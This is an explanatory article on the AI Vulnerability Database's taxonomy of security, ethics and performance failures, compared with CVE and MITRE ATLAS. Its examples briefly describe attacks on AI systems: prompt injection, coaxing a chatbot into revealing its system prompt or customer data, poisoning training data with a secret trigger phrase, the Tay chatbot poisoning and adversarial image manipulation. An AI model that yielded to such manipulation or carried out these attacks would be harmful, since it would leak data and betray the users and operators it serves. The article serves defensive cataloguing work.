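# The AVID taxonomy: sorting AI failures into security, ethics and performance

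## What the AI Vulnerability Database is and what it counts as a vulnerability

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public, open-source collection of records of AI failures. Its editors sort each failure into categories using a taxonomy. The best-known part, the effect view, sorts failures by what goes wrong, under the headings Security, Ethics and Performance. The lifecycle view sorts the same failures by the stage of development they belong to. AVID covers failures of models, of the datasets behind them and of whole systems. Its records include a language model that associates professions with one gender, a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a malware detector that attackers learned to fool.

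AVID was designed to cover both attacks and accidents, which security catalogues do not usually mix. This required a much broader definition of "vulnerability" than the ordinary one in computer security.

### Founder, organisation and first release

Subho Majumdar, then a machine-learning scientist at the streaming company Twitch, founded AVID. According to AVID's *2023 in review*, a small group wrote the first records, built the website and put the taxonomy together over the 2022 holiday season, and version 0.1 went live in January 2023. Many of the earliest records have identifiers that begin with AVID-2022 because the group prepared them in November and December 2022.

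The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), the nonprofit that runs AVID, was formed after the database and gained US nonprofit status in April 2023. Its founding directors include Nathan Butters, a product manager at Salesforce, and Brian Pendleton, an AI security researcher. By the end of that year, its board also included Rumman Chowdhury and Kush Varshney, two well-known figures in responsible AI. AVID described itself as a grassroots effort "with no deep pockets", but it won a grant in May 2023 from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation at Columbia University. The plans for the grant included a community-led editorial process and a community-led taxonomy of failures, according to the Brown Institute's *AVID* page. The team also planned to release a version 1 by the end of summer 2023, according to *AI Vulnerability Database*, the project's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.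 AVID's own list of its work that year includes a taxonomy working group, which started in July, but not a version 1.

Version 0.1 was small, with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports alongside the taxonomy, but Majumdar promised quick growth in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. He intended the effect view for auditors, who want to know what harm a system might do, and the lifecycle view for developers, who want to know at which stage of their work to look for it.

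The 13 entries illustrate what the founders meant by a vulnerability. Three report bias in language models that contributors had tested themselves, and the other ten describe public incidents. In one, Facebook's translation software rendered "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest. In another, a security robot fell into a fountain. In one of the few entries with anything like an attacker, fourth graders used a photo of the intended recipient to open facial-recognition lockers run by Hive Box, a parcel-locker company.

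### The catalogues AVID drew on

Software security already had shared lists of this kind when AVID began. The oldest one that AVID drew on is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which dates from 1999. It gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own identifier, so two companies discussing a bug can be sure they mean the same one. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) builds on that list. Every vulnerability in it has a CVE identifier, and NVD analysts aim to add the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score.

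MITRE, the nonprofit corporation that manages CVE, also publishes two catalogues of what attackers do. ATT&CK describes the goals and techniques of people who break into computer systems, and ATLAS does the same for people who attack AI systems. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate project, collects accounts of deployed AI systems that failed.

Majumdar likened AVID's taxonomy to ATT&CK and ATLAS, and its vulnerability records to CVE entries. AVID was meant to connect all of these. Its *Introduction* describes the database as an extension of NVD, ATLAS and AIID that connects them and also covers unintentional failures.

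Suppose a developer downloads a language model and wants to know whether it treats women and men differently. NVD is unlikely to help, since a biased model need not contain a security bug, and ATLAS will not help because nobody has attacked anything. AIID might describe a deployed product that went wrong, but the developer needs information about this particular model, including what data it was tested on and how to repeat the test. AVID's makers wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that practitioners were shipping models with "very little structured, reproducible information on their downstream risks". They proposed a database with details down to the individual model and dataset, under a single taxonomy. In *Hello World!*, the project's first blog post, Sasikanth argued for a single taxonomy because models go wrong in fairness, robustness, privacy and reliability, and a practitioner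 has to deal with all of these in the same pipeline.

The makers also hoped the database would have readers outside engineering. Communities harmed by an AI system could use evidence from the database to contest it, and regulators could see which companies' products did the most damage. A list of only attacks would be of little use to either group.

### Two definitions of a vulnerability

In its FAQ, AVID counts both classic security weaknesses that malicious actors can exploit and "modes of unintentional failures" as AI vulnerabilities. Its examples of unintentional failures are demographic bias in a dataset or model, incomplete or poor-quality data, and a model whose output changes a great deal when its input changes a little. According to AVID, all of these unintentional failures may have a lasting impact on the world.

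The CVE programme's definition is much narrower. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, resulting in harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Computer security traditionally protects these three properties, which mean that outsiders cannot read the data, that they cannot alter it, and that the system stays up for the people who need it. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. But the rules direct the organisations that assign CVE identifiers not to count conditions without a security impact. The examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and other breaches of security policy.

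This difference has existed since AVID began. The March 2021 version of the CVE Program's *Terminology* page already required both an exploitable weakness and harm to the same three properties. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page ties the term even more closely to software. It places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes the fix as typically a change to the code. That fits a biased model badly. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that fixing a fault in a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose.

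CVE's definition of a vulnerability does not exclude AI. The CVE Program forbids the organisations that assign its identifiers from deciding a case on the type of technology alone, and it names artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. According to its minutes, the CVE Board has discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get an identifier. The playbook covers prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that a language model follows as an instruction, and bugs in how programs load model files. The working group that drafted it stressed that most such problems arise in the applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

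In AVID's sense, harm is "unintentional" when a system causes it in ordinary use, without anyone trying to make the system misbehave. Whether the underlying fault was accidental does not distinguish AVID from CVE, because most software vulnerabilities start as honest mistakes in the code.

AVID's own examples show where the two definitions differ. Gender bias in a language model is a vulnerability under AVID's definition but not, by itself, under CVE's, because it gives an attacker no access and takes nothing offline. A model's oversensitivity to small changes in its input is harder to classify. If an attacker can use it to get malware past a detector, it looks like a security weakness under either definition. If it only makes a model misread a smudged form, AVID still counts it, but CVE has no reason to.

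CVE's boundary has not been easy to apply, even to attacks. Cattell and colleagues compare two cases from 2019. A weakness in Proofpoint's email-security system, which involved building a copycat of the system's machine-learning model, received a CVE identifier. In the other case, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to defeat a malware detector made by the company Cylance. CERT, a body that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a note about the discovery, but it received no CVE identifier. AVID has a record for each case.

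The dispute over AVID's taxonomy mostly comes from this difference in definitions, specifically whether a failure that nobody can exploit belongs on a list of vulnerabilities. Part of the disagreement is only about the word. Cattell and colleagues want a formal way to report bias, but observe that many important bias reports fall outside the accepted meaning of "vulnerability", so they propose the term "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. AVID now calls its definition a working one, and since its 2026 rebuild it has held off publishing new vulnerability records until the field agrees on what "vulnerability" means.

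### Vulnerabilities, reports and the bert-base-uncased record

AVID keeps two types of record. A vulnerability describes a failure mode, a way a system repeatedly goes wrong. A report describes one occurrence of a failure and includes the evidence for it. Several reports can support one vulnerability. In its documentation, AVID compares this to the AI Incident Database, where several news stories can belong to one incident.

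The standard example is AVID-2022-V001, which concerns gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018. AVID (2022) places it under Ethics, in the subcategory for group fairness, and lists two reports:

- AVID-2022-R0001 gives the model's result on HONEST, a score for hurtful sentence completions. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, in *HONEST*, devised the score. Their method gives a model template sentences to complete and checks the completions against a lexicon of hurtful words. Across the models and six languages in their study, 4.3% of completions were hurtful, and the hurtful ones followed patterns specific to language and gender.
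- AVID-2022-R0003 gives the result of a different test, on a dataset named WinoBias. The testers had the model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about people's professions, and AVID (2022) reports that its choices were significantly biased.

The vulnerability record correctly pairs R0001 with R0003, but AVID's documentation pairs R0001 with R0002, and the OECD's catalogue repeats the mistake. R0002 is about another model, xlm-roberta-base. The documentation also describes the two reports as using different metrics and datasets, which is true of R0001 and R0003, but R0001 and R0002 both use HONEST.

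The correction slightly affects how much the record proves. Two different tests of one model, one for insults and the other for stereotypes about work, are stronger evidence of a general failure mode than one test run on two models would be.

Each report also has one of four grades, which AVID's *Base Classes* page defines in order of how much quantitative evidence supports the report. The examples below come from AVID's *Database* page.

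| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful | ChatGPT links the wrong authors to papers (AVID-2023-R0002) |
| Advisory | A qualitative evaluation of multiple incidents | ChatGPT fails to follow constraints on its choice of words (AVID-2023-R0001) |
| Measurement | A quantitative evaluation, with its data and metric | GPT-4o mini's result on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks (AVID-2025-R0003) |
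| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | Gender bias in bert-base-uncased on HONEST (AVID-2022-R0001) |

Such a scale is less necessary for software vulnerability lists. A bug that lets an intruder in is usually either present or absent, and one working demonstration is enough to show that it is present. Machine-learning models, however, routinely make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a report of an easy way around the filter may be very useful. AVID also accepts reports of a single bad output, but it grades them as issues and reserves "detection" for results that have passed a numerical test.

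The grades do not measure how serious a failure is. A 2023 report that a user could get ChatGPT to execute code remotely "just by asking politely" is graded as an advisory, two steps below the detection of gender bias in bert-base-uncased, though most security teams would surely consider the remote code execution more serious.

Only three of the 13 vulnerabilities in AVID's first release, version 0.1, had reports. There were five reports in total, all on language models that contributors had tested for bias. The other ten entries, including the robot in the fountain, had only a description of the event, so they lacked the reproducible detail that was supposed to set AVID apart from the AI Incident Database.

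## How the taxonomy sorts a failure

AVID's editors label every record from one shared set of categories, so that an engineer, a product manager and a policy officer can discuss the same failure without each keeping a separate list. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes the categories as a "risk surface" for whatever someone is evaluating. The phrase resembles "attack surface", the security term for all the points where an intruder could get in, but a risk surface also includes the ways a system can go wrong without an intruder.

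An engineer working on a model that ranks job applicants might worry that this year's applicants differ from those in the training data. A product manager might worry that the rankings are poor, and a policy officer might worry that they favour men. AVID has a code for each concern (P0101, P0204 and E0101, respectively), and one record can include all three. This convenience is the makers' main argument for a common scheme.

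### The two views and the six stages

AVID's effect view is intended for auditors and its lifecycle view for developers, but some people are expected to need both, depending on the case.

The lifecycle view has six stages, which AVID took from CRISP-DM (the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining), a late-1990s framework for projects that look for patterns in company data.

| Stage | AVID's name | Work at this stage |
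|---|---|---|
| L01 | Business Understanding | Deciding what the system is for and what would count as success |
| L02 | Data Understanding | Gathering data and finding out what is in them |
| L03 | Data Preparation | Selecting, cleaning and formatting the data |
| L04 | Model Development | Choosing and training a model |
| L05 | Evaluation | Checking whether the model serves its purpose |
| L06 | Deployment | Putting the system into use |

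The taxonomy has no separate stage for monitoring or retraining a system after launch, so failures in live use have to go under L06. It is also unclear whether to file a failure under the stage where the fault enters or the stage where it shows. If the ranking model favours men because its training data came mostly from men, the fault entered at L02 or L03, but it only harms applicants at L06. A developer who wants to prevent similar failures would presumably prefer the earlier stage.

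AVID combines the effect and lifecycle views in a three-dimensional space. The dimensions are the domain (Security, Ethics or Performance), the category or subcategory within that domain, and the lifecycle stage. The effect view uses the first two dimensions, and the lifecycle view uses only the third.

Each subcategory belongs to one domain, so the three dimensions are not really independent. In practice the scheme works more like a grid, with subcategories as rows and the six stages as columns. The 16 Performance subcategories alone would make 96 cells.

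Most of these cells are probably of little interest, but the grid is a reasonable way to look for gaps. A team could notice, for instance, that it checks for unfairness at L05 but never at L02. The grid is less useful for reading a record with several subcategories and stages, because AVID attaches each one as a separate tag, and the tags don't show which effect goes with which stage.

### Security

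Each effect code begins with the letter of its domain. The first two digits identify the category, and the last two identify the subcategory. If the last two are 00, the code refers to the whole category. For example, S0600 is data poisoning in general, and S0601 is one type of data poisoning.

The table below lists the Security codes that appear in AVID's records and in 0DIN's guide to attacks on language models. 0DIN is a programme that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI. The examples are 0DIN's, except for the altered image and the Tay chatbot, which come from AVID.

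| Code | Name | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0300 | Over-permissive API | The interface to the model allows more than it should | Someone poses as an administrator and gets a support chatbot to disclose another customer's transactions |
| S0301 | Information leak | The system gives away information it should keep back | A user coaxes a company's model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions it works under |
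| S0302 | Excessive queries | Someone can send more requests than the system can bear | A flood of long queries slows a public service to a crawl |
| S0400 | Model bypass | Someone gets round what the model should catch or refuse | A researcher gets a coding assistant to attack other companies' systems |
| S0401 | Bad features | The model relies on signals that an attacker can manipulate | The same coding assistant |
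| S0403 | Adversarial example | Someone alters an input so that the model misreads it | A program keeps changing an image until the model misclassifies it |
| S0500 | Exfiltration | Someone gets the model or its data out of the system | An intruder extracts a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training |
| S0502 | Model theft | Someone ends up with a working copy of the model | The intruder uses those weights to build a near-identical model |
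| S0600 | Data poisoning | Someone corrupts the data a model learns from | Planted text gives a retrained model a secret trigger phrase |
| S0601 | Ingest poisoning | The corrupt data arrive through the channel that feeds the system new data | Twitter users teach the Tay chatbot to post abuse |

Many of these codes do not name effects, although they belong to the "effect" view. Ingest poisoning and excessive queries are attacker actions, an over-permissive API is a vulnerability, and only entries such as model theft name a loss. One attack can easily involve all three, so it is normal for a Security record to have more than one code.

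AVID (2023), for example, describes an exercise in which Microsoft's Azure Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, used an automated system to keep manipulating an image until a new Microsoft product misclassified it. AVID filed the exercise under S0403, for the doctored image, and S0301, for an information leak. AVID does not explain the second code, but a program that improves an image step by step needs to learn something from the model's answers, which is probably the leak AVID meant.

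### Ethics

The Ethics domain covers harms such as bias and abuse, which a system can cause whether or not anyone attacks it. Two of its codes recur in AVID's records and documentation.

| Code | Name | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0101 | Group fairness | The system treats some groups of people worse than others | bert-base-uncased links professions with one gender |
| E0301 | Toxicity | The system produces or spreads abusive content | A language model writes bullying messages |

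AVID's ethical concerns include not only unfair or abusive output but also deliberative misinformation, which means falsehoods spread on purpose. 0DIN applies that label to prompt injection and to poisoned training data. AVID also lists the lack of a global explanation, which is an account of how a model reaches its decisions in general, rather than why it made a particular one. This entry is very different from an ordinary vulnerability, because a model without such an explanation may never have harmed anyone.

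AVID codes copied from other organisations are worth checking, because the numbers can be wrong. 0DIN's S0301 and S0601 match AVID's own records, but 0DIN gives the wrong numbers for toxicity (AVID's E0301) and scaling (AVID's P0203). Although the names are correct, a program that sorts records by number would misfile them.

### Performance

The Performance table follows AVID's *Performance* page, with descriptions in plainer words. The last column shows whether AVID's name for each entry refers to a failure, a property a good system should have, or a safeguard.

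| Code | Name | Plain meaning | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0100 | Data issues | Faults in the supply of data cause problems | Failure |
| P0101 | Data drift | The inputs have changed over time | Failure |
| P0102 | Concept drift | The outputs or labels have changed over time | Failure |
| P0103 | Data entanglement | The model relies on a misleading correlation or a stand-in variable, such as postcode for ethnicity | Failure |
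| P0104 | Data quality issues | Data are missing or poor | Failure |
| P0105 | Feedback loops | The system affects the data that people later collect, and nobody has allowed for this | Failure |
| P0200 | Model issues | Whether the system performs as intended | Failure |
| P0201 | Resilience/stability | A small change in the input does not change the output | Property |
| P0202 | OOD generalization | The model works as well on data unlike its training data ("OOD" means out of distribution) | Property |
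| P0203 | Scaling | Training and use can cope with large amounts of data | Property |
| P0204 | Accuracy | The model does as well as one can realistically expect | Property |
| P0300 | Privacy | The system does not leak user information that rules and regulations protect | Property |
| P0301 | Anonymization | Hiding users' identities | Safeguard |
| P0302 | Randomization | Adding noise to data, as in differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person | Safeguard |
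| P0303 | Encryption | Encrypting the data that the system accesses | Safeguard |
| P0400 | Safety | Keeping the worst downstream harm as small as possible | Property |
| P0401 | Psychological safety | People do not meet unwanted content, such as pornography | Property |
| P0402 | Physical safety | The system's physical actions do not hurt anyone | Property |
| P0403 | Socioeconomic safety | The system does not damage people's job prospects or social standing | Property |
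| P0404 | Environmental safety | The system does not harm the environment | Property |

AVID's description of concept drift may mislead a specialist. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, such as when an email that counted as harmless last year counts as spam now. AVID's description mentions only a shift in the outputs or labels, which can happen just because more spam is arriving.

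#### Why privacy and safety are here

AVID puts both privacy leaks and a death on the road under Performance, although most readers would look for privacy under Security or Ethics, and few would think of a death as a performance problem. AVID's page gives little explanation, beyond introducing Performance as the domain for deficiencies such as privacy leakage or a lack of robustness. "Performance" probably covers everything a system has to do properly, including obeying the law and not hurting anyone. AVID's definition of privacy fits this reading, because it is based on what rules and regulations require.

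This placement makes some sense for accidents. A chatbot that repeats a customer's phone number to a stranger, with no attacker involved, has failed to meet a requirement, and P0300 is a fair label. But if the stranger tricked the chatbot into revealing the number, S0301 fits at least as well. The same information leaks in both cases, yet the two records could end up in different domains. Someone who wants to find every privacy failure in AVID therefore has to search both Security and Performance.

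Safety overlaps with Ethics in a similar way. A hiring model that marks down women is unfair to a group (E0101) and also damages their job prospects (P0403). Abusive messages are both toxic (E0301) and unwanted (P0401). The clearest overlap between Security and Performance is a flood of queries, which is an attack (S0302) on a system that cannot cope with the volume (P0203). 0DIN labels that attack as both excessive queries and scaling.

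AVID allows several codes on one record, so these overlaps are not errors. But two careful people could label the same failure differently, so counts of records by domain may depend partly on who did the labelling. A low count of privacy failures, for example, would not show that such failures are rare.

#### Reading a code that names something good

Some AVID codes name a problem, such as P0101 for data drift, but others name a property that was missing. A record with the code P0204, for accuracy, therefore reports a lack of accuracy. Readers can use the table consistently only if they put "a problem with" in front of every name. The makers treated the difference loosely even within a single code, P0200, which is named "Model issues" but described as the ability of the AI to perform as intended.

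The codes for the three privacy safeguards are harder to use. "A problem with encryption" could mean that nobody encrypted the data, that someone broke the encryption, or that the encryption worked and the data leaked by another route. If researchers identify people in a supposedly anonymous dataset, P0301 is clearly right. But if a chatbot with no safeguards gives out a phone number, picking one of the three codes would mean guessing which safeguard would have prevented the leak. The broader P0300 is the better choice there, with the cause explained in the text of the record.

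The mixture is easier to understand if one imagines an auditor using the table as a checklist before anything has gone wrong. The auditor of a new system can sensibly ask "Is the model accurate?", "Are the data encrypted?" and "Have the data drifted?" The names become inconsistent only when an editor uses the same list to label a failure that has already happened.

### The Tay chatbot from start to finish

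Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. Microsoft apologized publicly in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

Earlier chatbots followed scripts, but Tay's conversations could directly influence what it said later. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a version of MITRE's case study, describes a coordinated attack that encouraged people to tweet abuse at the bot until it produced similar abuse. This version lists no CVE entries for the case.

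In AVID the case is AVID-2022-V013, and AVID's *Schema* page gives it four codes. An editor could reach them as follows:

1. The attackers changed what Tay learned by feeding it abusive tweets, so this is data poisoning. The tweets came in through the channel Tay learned from, which makes S0601 (ingest poisoning) more exact than S0600. An adversarial example (S0403) would be a poor fit, because that usually means fooling a model with a doctored input while leaving the model itself as it was.
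2. Tay's tweets attacked people for their race, sex or religion, which is a failure of group fairness, E0101.
3. They were also abusive, and E0301 (toxicity) covers that whether or not the abuse is aimed at a group.
4. All of this happened while the public was using Tay, so the stage is L06, deployment. For a model that learns only before release, poisoned data would more naturally belong to L02 or L03.

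S0601 describes how the attackers got in, and the two Ethics codes describe what Tay said as a result. If AVID had kept only S0601, a security team could still find the case, but someone looking for chatbots that had abused minorities would miss it. With only the Ethics codes, the record would look much like that of a model that had learned prejudice from ordinary training data, which needs a different remedy. Microsoft could have protected Tay by restricting what it learned from strangers, but that would not help a model whose original training data were biased.

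The record has no Performance code, although P0401 (psychological safety) would fit tweets most people would not want to see. AVID's editors may have thought toxicity already covered it. AVID now keeps its older records as legacy entries, with a note that those from before 2025 were made when the database had a broader scope.

### Tags, and how other taxonomies fit on the same record

AVID publishes its codes in a format from MISP, an open-source platform that security teams use to share information about threats. *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025) describes a simple structure for three-part tags, called "triple tags". The namespace identifies the taxonomy, the predicate is a broad category within it, and the value is a narrower one. A single file in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily, defines the namespace and lists the permitted predicates and values.

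For AVID's effect view, the namespace is `avid-effect`, the predicate is the domain and the value is the code. Tay's three effect tags are therefore:

- `avid-effect:security:S0601`
- `avid-effect:ethics:E0101`
- `avid-effect:ethics:E0301`

The tag for L06 comes from the lifecycle view, which AVID specifies as a taxonomy of its own.

AVID's effect view has three levels (domain, category and subcategory), but a MISP tag has room for only two after the namespace. AVID therefore treats both categories and subcategories as values, so S0600 and S0601 both come directly after `security`. To find every case of data poisoning, a program has to look for codes beginning with S06, because the tag has no separate part for the category.

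The namespace lets one record carry tags from several taxonomies. A tag from another scheme starts with a different namespace, so it cannot be confused with AVID's even if the two schemes use the same words. AVID's *garak* page gives an example from garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. One of its tests, for bullying, has two tags: `risk-cards:lmrc:bullying`, from a separate list of language-model risks, and `avid-effect:ethics:E0301`. The first tag records that the abuse was bullying, while the second lets someone group the test with other toxicity tests, whatever their more specific names.

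AVID's makers wanted this flexibility because developers often already have a list of risks suited to their own field and would be unlikely to give it up for a new one. With MISP tags, they can keep their list by writing it as a JSON file in the same structure, which they can also submit to AVID's public collection. AVID mentions MITRE ATLAS as a scheme that people could attach in this way, so the Tay record could in principle carry an ATLAS tag for the attackers' technique next to AVID's tags for the result. In March 2026, MISP also added taxonomies for the EU's AI Act and for AI safety and bias to its own collection.

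However, putting two tags on a record does not translate one scheme into the other. ATLAS has a technique for poisoning training data, and 0DIN lists it beside S0600 and S0601, but a person had to match them. The MISP format cannot express whether two tags mean the same thing, one is broader than the other, or they describe different parts of the same event.

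## The case for classifying attacks, or for a narrower list

MITRE ATLAS covers only attacks on AI systems. This suits the people who defend those systems, because if they know what steps attackers take and why, they can block the next step or watch for it. ATLAS leaves out accidents because they involve no attacker whose next step defenders could block.

Two Finnish papers from 2024 call for a proper catalogue of AI vulnerabilities and criticise both AVID's categories and its records.

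### ATLAS in 2026

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in autumn 2020 with IBM, Nvidia and other partners. MITRE describes the matrix as a framework for security analysts who detect and respond to threats against machine-learning systems.

The catalogue consists mainly of tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. In MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file behind the catalogue, 14 of the 16 tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is trying to". Fourteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, the parent catalogue, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that access matters so much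 because someone who can only query a public model is in a very different position from someone who holds its weights.

In September 2025 the catalogue had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By August 2026 it had 101 techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, and 57 case studies, according to EC-Council, a security training body. MITRE now updates it every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also describes wider coverage of language models and AI agents, and a new type of report for analysing major incidents quickly.

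MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Reading a target's journal articles for clues is "feasible", for example, while scanning its systems is "realized". AVID's four grades of evidence apply to individual reports, so they cannot show in the same way which kinds of attack a defender should worry about first.

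Labels of this kind can help defenders find steps that several attacks share. In its investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, MITRE (2026) matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and mapped the order of the steps. It was looking for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers relied on, because blocking one may stop several attacks at once. A list of harms would not reveal these chokepoints, because attacks that share a step can end in different harms.

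Other security catalogues also keep to attacks. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a draft taxonomy on 9 November that focuses on attacks on AI agents and sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. ATT&CK, the parent of ATLAS, gained AI-focused techniques in October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so the line between the two is becoming less clear.

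### What AVID added and what it borrowed

In its FAQ, AVID gives its coverage of unintentional failures as the difference from ATLAS.

AVID borrowed heavily from MITRE's ATLAS for the attacks themselves. Two of its 2023 records, V013 on backdoors in mobile apps and V014 on fooling antivirus software, have the same titles and the same last two digits in their ID numbers as case studies in MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes. The first 16 vulnerabilities in AVID's 2023 list all appear to cover the same subjects as ATLAS case studies. One of them, a camera-hijack attack on a facial-recognition system, is almost certainly the case that MITRE (2023) says cost a foreign tax authority more than $77 million.

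The next eight records in AVID's list are very different. They include reports of a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, and a scheduling algorithm that allegedly caused money problems for Starbucks employees. AVID was set up to add failures like these, which ATLAS would not cover.

### The PyTorch case under both schemes

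PyTorch is a widely used software library for machine learning. From 25 to 30 December 2022, some people who installed its pre-release version on Linux also got malicious code. An attacker had uploaded a package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, under the name of a component that PyTorch needed. The installation program gave PyPI priority over other sources, so it fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one. The malicious code collected usernames and files, including login keys, from the machine and sent them out.

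AVID (2023) records this attack as AVID-2023-V015, with the class "ATLAS Case Study". The ATLAS labels below come from PromptRiskDB's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, a copy of MITRE's case study.

| | AVID | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Security; S0202 (software compromise); stages L02 to L06 | Initial Access; Collection; Exfiltration |
| What a reader learns | Someone tampered with software, and the problem concerns nearly every stage of a project | The attacker got in, gathered data and took the data out, in that order |
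| What the labels leave out | The theft, and the order of events | Which stages of a project the problem concerns |

A security analyst would find the ATLAS labels more useful. They show that the attacker was after data, and each one suggests a defense: checking where packages come from, restricting what installed code can read, and watching for data leaving the network. The analyst can also look up the entry technique in MITRE's *AI Software*, which cites the PyTorch case alongside other ways of tampering with software that AI developers use.

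AVID has a code for exfiltration, S0500, but its editors did not use it here. They may have reserved it for theft of a model or its data, whereas this attacker took files from users' machines. AVID's list of affected stages is accurate but not very informative. It includes every stage except business understanding (L01), because the attack could affect anyone using the library, whatever point their project had reached.

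Still, a developer who wants to know what could go wrong while preparing data or training a model can find this case through AVID's stages, but not through the three ATLAS tactics. Since the two sets of labels give different information, it makes sense to put both on the same record, but this only works for attacks. The Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona fits AVID's code for physical safety but no ATLAS tactic, so someone who searched AVID only by ATLAS label would miss it and every other accident.

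### Pispa and Halunen's objections to the categories

Pispa and Halunen (2024) reviewed AVID, ATLAS and four other frameworks and guides in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*. They judged AVID to be the only one intended as a vulnerability framework for AI, but they were not satisfied with it.

They do not recommend ATLAS as a replacement. One weakness can make several attacks possible, so a list organised by attack has to repeat the weakness under each of them or leave unclear where it belongs. They also find ATLAS too detailed for someone who wants to see at a glance which parts of a system are vulnerable. These are good reasons not to use ATLAS as a list of vulnerabilities, but MITRE does not present ATLAS as such a list.

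Their biggest complaint is that AVID covers only the development phase, which would leave no place for problems that arise after release, such as sensor feeds that get worse over time. If they were right, AVID would be of little use for systems already in operation.

The taxonomy does not support this. The PyTorch record had the deployment label (L06) from March 2023, before Pispa and Halunen consulted AVID's website in January 2024. A failing sensor could go under data quality (P0104) or, if its readings gradually shift, data drift (P0101). Feedback loops (P0105) can hardly occur before a system is in use.

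AVID's lifecycle has no stage for maintenance and retraining, though, which is a real gap. Pispa and Halunen prefer the lifecycle published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, partly because it includes both. But their own taxonomy puts maintenance under deployment, and AVID could do the same by adding a sentence to its definition of L06.

They also object that some categories are too broad, such as environmental safety (P0404), and others too narrow, such as excessive queries (S0302). The contrast is fair, since environmental safety could cover anything from the electricity a model uses to a chemical spill caused by a faulty controller, which have almost nothing in common for an engineer. Excessive queries, at the same level of the taxonomy, is one specific kind of misuse with a fairly obvious remedy, limiting requests. Counts by subcategory mean little when the subcategories differ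 this much in breadth.

However, their alternative has a single "safety" attribute for harm to people, the environment or society in general, which is much broader than the category they criticise. Some breadth is probably unavoidable in a scheme that sorts by consequence, because very different faults can lead to similar harm.

Tuovinen and Halunen's objection to AVID's category for a missing global explanation is more persuasive. In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), they agree that being able to explain a system's decisions helps, but ask what the vulnerability is when nobody can. Nobody can exploit the lack of an explanation in itself. They also cite research showing that methods for explaining a model can create a weakness, by making it easier to degrade the model's performance or infer sensitive information from it.

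AVID's best answer is probably one of its own records, AVID-2022-V007. Israel's tax authority used an opaque algorithm to impose fines and reportedly refused to explain to a farmer how it had calculated the amount. An auditor would want to know about the refusal, because a fine is hard to contest without knowing the reason for it. But it was the authority that refused, and a better model might not have changed that. The category belongs on an auditor's checklist rather than a list of technical vulnerabilities.

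### Their three-step alternative

Pispa and Halunen propose to describe each vulnerability in three steps:

1. Find the phase it belongs to: development of the system, training of the model, or deployment.
2. List which of seven attributes it compromises: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness or safety.
3. Rate how far it can push the system from its intended behaviour, and how much control an attacker gets.

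The third step uses this scale:

| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs correctly, or other safeguards correct it in time | A weakness worth monitoring in case it becomes exploitable |
| 2 | Works normally but at reduced capacity | Slower or less accurate results |
| 3 | Does nothing or becomes unavailable | An overloaded service |
| 4 | Takes unintended actions within its normal limits, which the attacker cannot choose | A self-driving car behaves erratically |
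| 5 | Takes actions within its normal limits that the attacker chooses | The attacker makes the car brake on command |
| 6 | Takes actions outside its limits, which the attacker cannot fully control | A connected database is corrupted |
| 7 | Takes actions outside its limits that the attacker chooses | The attacker installs software on the machines running the system |

Pispa and Halunen try the scheme on two attacks from the research literature. One altered road signs so that image classifiers misread them. Pispa and Halunen assign it to deployment, list accuracy and safety as the compromised attributes, and rate it at level 3, because a car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit will not necessarily speed up. They raise the rating to level 4 if the attacker makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign, because the car would probably brake.

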